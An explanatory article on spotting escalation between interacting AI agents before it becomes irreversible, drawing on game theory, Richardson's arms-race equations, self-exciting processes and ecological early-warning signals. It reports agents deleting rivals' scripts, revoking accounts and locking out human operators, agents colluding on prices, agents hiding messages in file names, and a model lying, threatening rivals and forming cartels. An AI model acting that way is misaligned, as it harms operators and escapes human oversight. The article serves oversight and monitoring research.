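# Detecting Escalation Between Interacting Agents Before It Becomes Irreversible

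## What escalation between agents is and when it becomes irreversible

Escalation between agents is a sequence in which two or more agents respond to each other with increasingly severe, frequent or broad actions. Suppose two AI agents, language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, messages or a browser, work on the same server. One employee has told the first agent to keep the company's payment form running, and the form depends on an old version of a program. Another employee has told the second agent to update every program on the server. Neither agent has any information about the other. The second agent installs the new version, the form breaks, and the first agent restores the old version. The second agent reinstalls the new version and adds a script that repeats the installation every minute. The first agent deletes the script and changes the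 permissions on the program's folder so that the second can no longer write to it. The second agent, which has administrator rights, then stops the first agent's processes and removes its account. The payment form is now down, and the only agent instructed to maintain it cannot log in.

Both instructions were reasonable. The trouble came from putting the two agents into one multi-agent system, where agents' actions change the conditions under which the others act. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They consider a single organisation that controls all of its agents, which is about the easiest case, and still list clashing objectives among six ways such a system can fail.

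Two agents are in a retaliation loop when each hostile act is a response to the other agent's last one. The loop grows or dies out depending on its reply gain, which is the size of a response divided by the size of the act that prompted it.

A group can also deteriorate without any two members feuding. In norm erosion, agents follow a shared rule less and less often, as each breach makes further breaches more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens with a common resource. One agent takes too much, others take more in response, and the resource runs down faster. Similarly, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to badly weaken the convention against using them. He thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely at the second, third or a later use than at the first (*On Escalation*,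 1965, excerpt reprinted by the Hudson Institute).

### Disagreements, stampedes and collusion

Many conflicts never escalate. *On Stages of Conflict Escalation* (Allwood and Ahlsén, 2015) counts two parties as in conflict if they believe their interests are incompatible or act against each other. Two agents arguing in a code review about which library to use would meet that definition, but this is ordinary disagreement as long as each reply is no more heated than the last. Rising heat doesn't settle whether a conflict has escalated, either. In the televised political debates that Allwood and Ahlsén studied, attacks and counterattacks intensified until both politicians were shouting, and then the host cut in or one of them fell silent. For agents on a server, a better marker is probably whether an act reduces what the other agent can do, as deleting its script would but a sharp comment would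 not.

A rush for a scarce resource can look much like escalation on a chart of activity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents were responding to the crowding, not punishing each other, and a rationing rule would have removed the problem. Two agents in a feud, however, may keep fighting after there is enough for both.

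Agents collude when they cooperate even though the people in charge wanted them to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

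The distinction matters because fixing one failure can worsen another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that prominent recent incidents involved unsanctioned coordination, as when OpenAI agents attacking the company Hugging Face used file names as a hidden message board. Agents that resist such group pressure might stick too stubbornly to their own tasks. After Anthropic added training meant to make Claude resist adversarial agents, the model run in a simulated contest between vending businesses lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels, which a monitor that rewards agents for getting along would have missed.

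### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model of why two parties who would both gain from restraint may fail to show it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

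Defecting scores more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average 2.5. On the server, cooperating would mean leaving the other agent's change in place and asking about it, and defecting would mean overwriting it.

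A single round of the game contains no escalation. When the game is repeated, each player can retaliate against a defection, and the threat of retaliation can keep both players cooperating or start a cycle of retaliation. Even then, the game cannot represent growing severity, because it has only two moves and a second defection is no worse than the first.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict between parties whose interests partly overlap as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Mutual defection qualifies, since both players would prefer the 3 they each get from cooperating to the 1 they each get from defecting. The outcome of 5 and 0 does not, because the only way to help the loser is to take something from the winner. By this definition, a swift and total victory of one agent over another may not be a conflict.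 Escalation concerns how the agents reached an outcome, so a monitor has to track the steps that led there.

### How the way back closes

The point of no return is the moment after which the available interventions can no longer restore the earlier state without unacceptable expense or harm. It depends on the overseers as much as on the agents. For example, data that an agent deletes may be unrecoverable unless the company has a recent backup. Ecologists use a similarly practical standard. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) lists the collapse of fisheries and the die-off of coral reefs among changes that may be impossible to reverse on the timescales that matter to managers. Escalation can reach this point in four ways.

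Destruction is the plainest way for escalation to become irreversible. If the second agent had deleted the company's payment records and their only copy, a truce one minute later would not have brought them back. Escalation can also destroy rules. Kahn thought it seldom possible to restore "traditions, customs or conventions that have been shattered", since states have no legislature to set new ones and must bargain instead. Rules are easier to restore among agents inside one company, because the operator can rewrite their instructions, while agents that belong to rival companies are in a position closer to that of states.

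Sometimes nothing is destroyed, but the parties who could reverse the damage are locked out. An agent with administrator rights can remove another agent's account or login keys with a single command. In many runs of a contest that Anthropic staged between Claude agents over a shared backend, one agent ended the dispute by revoking the others' access. A lockout becomes final when it also covers the human operators, who could otherwise reinstate every account through the hosting company's control panel. Without their own credentials, they depend on the winning agent to cooperate.

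Hostility can also outlast its cause. Suppose the operator of the invented server notices the clash and cancels the update task. The scripts that each agent left behind will go on stopping the other's processes, and if an agent's stored notes describe the other as a saboteur, the other's next harmless restart may provoke a new attack. Ecology has parallels. *Detecting shifts in nonlinear dynamics using Empirical Dynamic Modeling with Nested-Library Analysis* (2024) cites Australian kelp forests that gave way to seaweed turf within a few years and showed no sign of recovery when the climate stress eased, and a Baltic Sea ecosystem that has not recovered from an abrupt shift around 1990. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* (2019) explains that positive feedbacks hold each alternative state in place in such systems, an effect ecologists call hysteresis. When feedback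 sustains a conflict between agents, someone has to break that feedback as well as remove the original cause.

Speed can also make escalation irreversible. Two scripts that undo each other's work once a second will complete 600 rounds in the ten minutes an engineer may take to read a message and open a laptop. Anthropic observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, adds that interaction between AI agents could make the escalatory effects of cyber-incidents harder to predict and plan for, so the engineer may have no response prepared. The harm from speed is mostly that destruction or a lockout happens before anyone can act. This makes speed the easiest of the four to counter in principle, because an automatic stop can act as fast as the scripts.

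### When a warning is useful

An early-warning indicator is a quantity, measured during the interaction, that changes before the point of no return. On the server, it could be the number of times per hour that one agent undoes another's work. When the indicator crosses a chosen level, the monitor raises an alarm. The lead time is the time between that alarm and the point of no return. A false alarm is one raised about an interaction that would have stayed harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags.

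For a warning to be of use, it must leave room for somebody to act on it:

detection delay + response time < time left

The detection delay is the time from the first visible sign of escalation to the alarm. The response time is the time from the alarm until an intervention takes effect. The time left is measured from the first visible sign to the point of no return. For an intervention to take effect before that point, the response time must be shorter than the lead time, which is the time left minus the detection delay.

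A good monitor can easily fail this test. In an invented example, the first reversal on the server comes at 2:00 and the irreversible deletion at 2:40. The monitor counts reversals every ten minutes and waits for two high counts in a row to avoid false alarms, so it raises the alarm at 2:20. The engineer on call needs 25 minutes to respond and arrives five minutes too late. A rule that automatically paused both agents within a minute of the alarm would have stopped them with 19 minutes to spare. The company could instead require only one high count, which would give the engineer ten more minutes but would also flag every pair of agents that happened to correct the same file a few times in one morning. Waiting for stronger evidence leaves less time to act on it. In the extreme case, the removal of an account is unmistakable evidence of escalation but comes too late to be of much use as a warning.

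The time a response needs depends on the intervention point, a stage of escalation at which a particular action can still stop or undo the escalation. A message explaining the other agent's instructions might have been enough after the first reversal but not after the permissions changed.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary is older than AI agents. Kahn's *On Escalation* arranged the choices open to two hostile states on a ladder of 44 rungs, which Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) describes as increasingly risky, provocative and violent options in seven groups. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", which The Harvard Crimson's 1965 review explained as one in which neither side takes its opponent's demands seriously. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a nation fires its entire arsenal. Kahn called the ladder a methodological device and wrote that none of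 its paths to all-out war was inevitable. He had changed his mind since 1960, when, according to the magazine Prospect, he wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step, particularly early on.

Kahn argued that either side in a conflict between states could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match it, so each is deterred mainly by the fear that the other will react or overreact. An agent that does not anticipate the other's reaction lacks this deterrent. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, similarly criticizes the Cold War literature for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had crossed the nuclear threshold.

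The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), offered one explanation for why each side keeps escalating. In his spiral model, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises it, one state punishes another in the false expectation that it will behave better. The other, angry or frightened, behaves worse, and the first concludes that the punishment was too mild. Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which concessions make things worse because the other side takes them for weakness and demands more. The two models call for opposite remedies, but a record of each side's actions isn't enough to tell which one applies. That depends partly on whether the other side has wider aims than it admits.

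In *Three Types of Spirals*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera thought that Jervis had left the causes of spirals too vague, and distinguished three. A state may threaten others knowingly because it sees no other way to be safe. It may overestimate how readily others give in to threats. Or it may harm another state's interests without realising it, and then treat the hostile reply as unprovoked. The United States did this in 1950, when its forces approached the Yalu River without grasping how much China wanted to keep them away. The example of the invented server is also of this third type. That is mildly encouraging, because Van Evera's remedy for such spirals is to study the other side's interests, and an overseer can simply tell each agent what the other's instructions are.

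Friedrich Glasl, an Austrian researcher on conflict in organisations, described escalation as a descent through nine stages. In the first three both parties can still win, in the next three one wins at the other's expense, and in the last three both lose. He matched the stages to remedies, from mediation in the earlier stages to forcible intervention at the end. Irenees, an online library on peace and conflict, places a decisive threshold at stage seven, where the parties move from threats to attacks on the other side's base of power. Removing an agent's account fits that description well.

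Stage models are limited as monitoring tools because real conflicts skip stages and run on several levels at once. Irenees reports the view that all such models are gross simplifications. Allwood and Ahlsén compared five, including Glasl's, and found that only one included de-escalation. They concluded that the right number of stages depends on the kind of conflict. We therefore shouldn't expect a conflict between two programs to follow the nine stages in Glasl's model.

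*Resilience and Resource Management* (2015) credits ecologists and climate scientists with most of the search for generic signs that a system is near a threshold. One such sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Signs like this might warn of escalation even when its stages aren't known. Hammond and colleagues list conflict as one of three basic ways systems of advanced AI agents can fail, along with collusion and miscoordination (failure among agents that share a goal). They expect that handing decisions to AI agents could increase both the speed and the scale of conflict, but they also think AI systems could help mediate conflicts and monitor agreements. When they wrote, in early 2025, AI systems were not yet interacting in large numbers in settings where their interests only partly overlapped.

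## Mathematical models of retaliation

The oldest attempt to say in numbers when mutual provocation runs away concerns arms races. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, published two equations in 1919 for a pair of rivals that arm in response to each other. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as

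dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides of the equations are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky represents one side's reaction to its rival, building faster the more arms the rival has. The term −ax represents restraint, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of keeping up one's own arms. The constant g is a standing grievance, positive for a dissatisfied side and negative for a contented one. The rival's corresponding coefficients are l, b and h. For the two agents on the server, x and y could be hostile acts per hour, weighted by severity. Then k would measure how strongly an agent reacts to the other's acts, and a would measure how quickly its own hostility subsides when the other leaves it alone.

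### When an arms race is stable

The two sides are in balance when both rates of change are zero. To find out whether they return to that balance after a small push, let X and Y be their distances from it. The grievances cancel out, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now suppose one side moves up by X and stays there. Its rival climbs until restraint offsets reaction, at Y = (l/b)X. If the rival then stays at that level, the side that moved first heads for (k/a)Y, which is (kl/ab)X. One trip around the loop has multiplied the original push by kl/ab, so the push dies out only if

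ab > kl

For disturbances to fade, the product of the restraint terms, ab, must exceed the product of the reaction terms, kl. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive this more rigorously by combining the equations into one, whose solutions grow or shrink at rates r that satisfy r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0. The two rates are always real, and they add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is larger than kl, both rates are therefore negative and every disturbance fades. If kl is larger, one rate is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially.

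The ratios k/a and l/b are reply gains, and only their product determines whether the exchange escalates. An agent with a gain of 1.5 overreacts, but it is safe with a partner whose gain is 0.5, because the product is 0.75, which is below 1. If it faces a copy of itself, the product is 2.25 and the exchange escalates. An observer therefore can't certify an agent as safe by testing it alone or against one mild partner.

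Grievances don't appear in the condition, so two contented sides can still have an arms race. With a = b = 1, k = l = 2 and g = h = −10, the balance lies at 10 for each side. Both levels fall if they start at 9 and rise without limit if they start at 11. Richardson thought something like this had happened in Europe. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and assumed for simplicity that the two alliances had identical constants. The total should then grow at a rate proportional to its distance above the balance. According to the lecture notes, his four data points lay close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, implying a balance of about £195 million. On this reading, the race began because spending in 1909 was some £4 million above what trade and goodwill could offset.

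Four data points are weak evidence, and the combined budgets cannot show who was reacting to whom. Smith notes that the same exponential growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third. He reports that later statistical work found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, allowed that the constants may differ from nation to nation. A monitor would have to estimate them separately for each pair of agents, and again whenever somebody changes an agent's model, instructions or tools.

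Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In that respect they may suit software better than they suited governments, because a script that reinstalls a program every minute runs automatically, with no deliberation.

Stability also depends on what each side reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which a country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, replacing ky with K(y − x). The restraint term then becomes K + a for one side and L + b for the other, and since (K + a)(L + b) always exceeds KL, this version is always stable. Richardson rejected it as inadequate because arms races do occur. The distinction is still useful for agents, because an agent that only tries to keep level with its rival adds restraint automatically, while one that reacts to the rival's total does not.

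Delay can destabilize a pair that satisfies ab > kl. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assumed that both sides act on all information after the same lag. They proved that such a pair is stable only if the lag is below a certain limit, a third of what an earlier analysis had claimed. For two identical sides, the limit is π/(2(a + k)), or about 63 minutes when a = 1 and k = 0.5 per hour. Beyond it, each side keeps correcting for a situation that has already passed, and the swings get larger. This result depends on the lag also delaying each side's restraint. If each side responded to the burden of its own arms immediately and only its reaction to the rival came late, a pair with ab > kl would be stable at any delay. An observer should therefore measure how long an agent takes to register the effects of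 its own actions.

### Two loops with a gain above one

Two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clear example of escalation in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes two new copies of an out-of-print biology book on sale for over a million dollars each. Eisen worked out each seller's pricing rule by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days.

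Both rules make sense on their own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Profnath's factor was below one, and anyone who audited its program alone would have seen a seller that always undercut its rival. Eisen saw that the two prices would keep rising as long as the product of the two factors was greater than one.

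The loop was also highly predictable. Eight cycles at this rate turn the $3.54 million that Eisen recorded early on into $23.7 million, which is where the price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. In general,

cycles left = ln(limit ÷ current level) ÷ ln(gain)

where the limit is the level at which the damage becomes unacceptable. From $134.97, the old rules would have needed about 51 cycles to get back to the peak. A person who measured the gain over the first few cycles would have had some seven weeks of warning, whereas a person who waited for an absurd price would have used up most of that time. The same loop running once per second would take 51 seconds. An observer needs both the gain and the length of a cycle, and should start measuring while the level still looks normal.

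People can produce a gain above one even when they are trying to hold it at one. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's left index finger through a lever that measured the force. A motor began each trial with a push of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram letter. The researchers told each person to return the same force they had just felt, and neither person knew what the other had been told. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, and was 3.2 newtons higher after eight turns. A full cycle contains two turns, so the loop gain was about 1.9, well above that of the booksellers.

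To find the cause, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people individually. A motor pushed on each person's finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the touch a movement will cause and cancels part of the sensation, so a push feels about half as strong to the person making it. They suggest that two children who each insist the other hit harder may both be reporting what they really felt.

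Six pairs of people pressing fingers in a laboratory differ greatly from parties to a feud, and the sensory cancellation involved does not apply to AI agents, which have no sense of touch. Self-reports can mislead more generally, however, because two sides can each honestly report that they only matched the other while the exchange grows by 38% a turn. An overseer should therefore compute the reply gain from system logs, with both agents' acts on the same scale, and not from what the agents write about each other.

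### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *When in Doubt* recounts that tit-for-tat was the most successful strategy in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where every move was carried out and seen as intended. It did rather poorly in a new tournament with random errors.

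The reason is that it has no way to let a mistake go. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap, and they keep swapping until another mistake occurs. In round 5, for example, B is due to defect and A to cooperate. If B cooperates by accident, both will cooperate until the next mistake, but if A defects by accident, both will defect until then.

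Over a long game these accidents leave the players cooperating exactly half the time, however rare they are. Let d be the probability that a player defects in a given round and e the probability that a move comes out as the opposite of what the player intended. A tit-for-tat player defects if the other has just defected and no error occurs, or if the other has just cooperated and an error does occur:

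new d = (1 − e)d + e(1 − d) = d + e(1 − 2d)

The value of d stops changing only at one half, where 1 − 2d is zero. The error rate e affects only how quickly d approaches that value. The distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e each round, so it halves in about 34 rounds with one error in a hundred moves, and in about 350 rounds with one in a thousand. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

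The figure of one half depends on errors going both ways, with players mistaking defection for cooperation as well as cooperation for defection. On a server, an agent may be more likely to mistake a routine update for sabotage than the reverse. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, nothing restores cooperation, and both players end up defecting permanently.

Molander's remedy is to forgive some defections unconditionally. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player's cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes exploitation cheaper, so the question is how large q can be before defecting pays. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against a cooperating partner gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the player, now cooperating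 again, gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − q), and the defection doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3

Too much forgiveness would also reward a player who defects in every round. This player receives 5 when the partner forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. That average does not exceed the 3 from cooperation if q is at most one half, but the stricter limit is one third. With forgiveness included, the formula for d becomes e ÷ (1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − q)). If q is one third and players make one error per hundred moves, two generous players defect in about 3% of rounds, compared with 50% for two strict ones. The derivation assumes that there is always a next round. If an agent removes its rival's account, the game ends and the prospect of retaliation no longer restrains that agent.

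Experiments with people support forgiveness, but not necessarily in this form. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which their chosen moves were sometimes reversed. When the payoffs made lasting cooperation a rational option, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection, and many were forgiving. The study's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication, which succeeded.

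Generous tit-for-tat retaliates against a first defection two times out of three, so the successful players were more patient at the start than the formula recommends, probably because they remembered more than one round. Generous tit-for-tat uses only the previous round, so it cannot distinguish an isolated slip from repeated defection and has to forgive at random. A person who remembers two rounds can excuse one defection and punish a second. But a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row can be exploited. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, and is never punished.

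In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that random errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat. They recommend generosity as the remedy.

Being able to explain an accidental defection seems to help some language-model agents return to cooperation. In the noisy games of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona and no way to send messages played like harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that punishes each defection twice. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09. When they could send messages, the probability rose to 0.22, apparently because a partner whose messages had proved honest could explain an occasional defection as noise. Generous tit-for-tat would return with a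 probability of one third under the standard payoffs, so even the agents that could send messages look somewhat unforgiving. Agents with another persona almost always defected, with or without messages.

An observer can estimate such tendencies from a log. The 2026 study replayed each game and counted how often each known strategy would have made the move the agent intended. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) instead trained classifiers on artificial games between simple strategies, some with a 5% error rate. They then applied the best classifier to ten-round games played by language models from 2024. The strategies it identified varied with the model and the language of the prompt.

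Both methods need records that include defections. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical logs until an agent defects, so a record without defections doesn't show how an agent would respond to an accidental one. To find out before deployment, an overseer has to simulate accidental defections in a test environment and measure how often the agent retaliates and how often it then returns to cooperation.

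### Self-exciting processes and the branching ratio

After one mistake, strict tit-for-tat produces on average one further defection for every defection, and the feud never ends by itself. Generous tit-for-tat produces two thirds of a defection for each, so a single slip leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections in all, counting the slip. The same arithmetic works for agents that act at irregular times instead of in rounds. The statistician Alan Hawkes described the relevant model in 1971, and seismologists use a version of it for aftershocks. In a self-exciting or Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

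λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of hostile acts per hour at time t. The background rate μ covers acts that no earlier act provoked. The sum runs over all past acts, which happened at times tᵢ, and φ describes how much an act still raises the rate after a given interval. A common choice is φ(s) = nβe^(−βs), which is highest immediately after the act and then decays, so a triggered reply comes after 1/β hours on average. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further acts that one act directly triggers.

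If n is below one, an unprovoked act triggers n replies on average, these trigger n² more, and so on. The expected size of the whole cluster is

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

If each act provokes n further acts on average, with n below one, a single initial act leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − n) acts, including itself. This total is 2 for n = 0.5, 10 for n = 0.9 and 20 for n = 0.95, so a small error in n near the threshold of one makes a large difference to the forecast. Bursts also take longer to die down as n approaches one, which is a form of critical slowing down.

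Cluster sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of direct replies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, then 41% of clusters at n = 0.9 consist of a single unanswered act, while the standard deviation of cluster size is 30, three times the mean. Most provocations lead to little or no retaliation, and a few lead to very long feuds. Even at n = 1.2, above the threshold, about 69% of chains that start with one act die out without intervention. A monitor that halted every chain in such a system would mostly halt chains that would have ended anyway. For the same reason, a run of quarrels that ended on their own is poor evidence that the system is safe.

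With several agents, each has its own rate, and the acts of every agent can raise it:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₘ φᵢⱼ(t − tⱼₘ)

where tⱼₘ is the time of agent j's m-th act. The area under φᵢⱼ is nᵢⱼ, the average number of acts by agent i that one act by agent j directly triggers. These numbers form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue takes over the role of n. It is the factor by which the total number of acts eventually multiplies from one generation of replies to the next, and chains die out if it is below one. For two agents that react only to each other, it equals √(n₁₂n₂₁), so the condition is again that the product of the two gains is below one.

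Three agents can be unstable even if every pair is stable, as Smith also notes for Richardson's model. Suppose each act by one agent triggers an average of 0.6 acts from each of the other two. Any pair on its own has a loop gain of 0.36 and is stable, but in the group of three every act triggers an average of 1.2 others, so chains can grow without limit. An operator who adds a third agent to a stable pair therefore has to re-estimate the whole matrix. An agent with a large diagonal entry nᵢᵢ, such as one whose script retries a failed deletion every few seconds, can produce a burst of hostile acts with no opponent involved.

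Analysts usually estimate the branching ratio by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of μ, n and β that maximise Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫λ(t)dt. This expression is large when the modelled rate is high at the moments when acts occurred and low the rest of the time. The main practical difficulty is the small number of events. With 25 acts, an estimate near one would have a standard error of about 0.2 even if the analyst knew which act had triggered which. That is too large to distinguish a system safely below the threshold from one above it. A hundred acts would halve the error, but by then the damage may be irreversible. The basic model also gives every act equal weight. An analyst can scale φ by severity, so that deleting a script counts for more than restarting it, but this adds parameters to estimate from the same few events.

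A shared outside cause can look like retaliation, a problem Smith also describes for countries arming against a third. Suppose two agents never react to each other, but both restart services whenever the network fails. Their restarts will cluster in time, and a model with a constant μ can account for the clusters only through triggering. In a Hawkes process with a stable n, the variance of the counts in long time windows is about 1/(1 − n)² times their mean, which gives a quick estimate of n. Suppose the two agents together average 2 restarts in a calm hour and 20 in an hour with network trouble, with equal numbers of each kind of hour and no triggering. The hourly counts then have a mean of 11 and a variance of 92, so the quick estimate is n = 0.65, although the true value is zero.

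Letting the baseline rate μ vary with time and with known events, such as outages and software releases, corrects only for causes that somebody has recorded. The content of the acts is another clue, since a retaliating agent tends to target whatever the other has just changed, while two agents responding to an outage restart their own services. The most direct check is to pause one agent briefly. If the other's hostile acts die away, they were probably replies, but if they continue at the same rate, something else is driving them.

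## Critical slowing down as a warning of sudden change

In both Richardson's equations and self-exciting processes, disturbances take longer to die down as the loop gain approaches one. This critical slowing down is appealing as a warning sign because an observer could measure the delay directly, without knowing any of the constants or which act was a response to which. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about two decades testing whether it can warn of collapse in systems that nobody can model accurately, and most of the evidence on whether it could work for agents comes from their research.

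### A ball in a valley

The state of a system, such as the level of hostility between two agents, can be pictured as the position of a ball in a valley. The valley is full of syrup, which keeps the ball from overshooting the bottom, and small incidents are gusts of wind that push the ball. In a steep valley, the ball returns to the bottom before the next gust. If the valley grows shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly, and new gusts reach it before it has recovered from the old ones.

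The pushes then accumulate, so the ball strays farther from the bottom and the variance of its position rises. Each position also becomes more like the one before it, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the previous one. This correlation is zero if the last observation doesn't help predict the next, and close to one if the state barely changes between them. The ball's average position may hardly move meanwhile, so these statistics might change before the level of hostility does.

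*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the effect with a simulated population under light and heavy harvesting. The population's standard deviation was 0.091 under heavy harvesting, compared with 0.016 under light harvesting, and its lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.90, compared with 0.76. The population had not collapsed in either case.

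### The fold bifurcation and hysteresis

A valley can also disappear altogether. Suppose a calm valley and a hostile valley lie side by side with a ridge between them. In a fold bifurcation, the bottom of the calm valley and the top of the ridge move towards each other until they meet, and the ball rolls into the hostile valley. Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2013), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, give the standard equation for a system near a fold:

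dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, and we take higher values to mean more cooperation. The number μ measures how far conditions are from reaching the fold. When μ is positive, the rate of change is zero at the bottom of the calm valley, where x = √μ, and at the top of the ridge, where x = −√μ.

We can find the speed of recovery by substituting x = √μ + z, where z is a small displacement from the bottom. The right-hand side becomes −2√μ·z − z², and z² is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the rate 2√μ. If μ falls from 1 to 0.01, this rate falls from 2 to 0.2 and recovery takes ten times as long. The distance from the bottom to the ridge also shrinks from 2 to 0.2, so a much smaller push can send the system over. Once μ is below zero, x falls wherever it starts.

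Going back is harder because the hostile valley has its own fold, under different conditions. For example, two agents might share a server peacefully until the operator cuts its memory to 16 gigabytes, then start killing each other's processes. Every killed process restarts and reloads its data, so the feud uses more memory than peace did. Restoring the server to 17 gigabytes, where the agents had been calm, therefore doesn't end the feud. Ending it might take 32. Between 16 and 32 gigabytes, either peace or feud can persist, depending on what happened earlier. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it makes a warning before the first fold much more useful than one just after it.

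### Two agents with noisy replies

The same indicators follow from a simple retaliation loop. Let x and y be two agents' hostility in each round, measured from its usual level, so that an unusually calm round counts as negative. Each agent answers with k times the other's last act, plus a random disturbance of its own:

xₜ₊₁ = kyₜ + eₜ

yₜ₊₁ = kxₜ + fₜ

Adding the two lines gives an equation for the combined hostility s = x + y:

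sₜ₊₁ = ksₜ + uₜ

where u = e + f is the combined disturbance. Since u is unrelated to anything that happened before, the only link between one round and the next is the factor k, and the lag-1 autocorrelation of s is exactly k. For the variance V, the equation implies V = k²V + U, where U is the variance of the disturbances. Solving for V gives

V = U/(1 − k²)

Scheffer and colleagues derive the same formula for any system that recovers exponentially between regular shocks. With U = 1, it gives:

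| k (also the lag-1 autocorrelation) | Variance | Rounds for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

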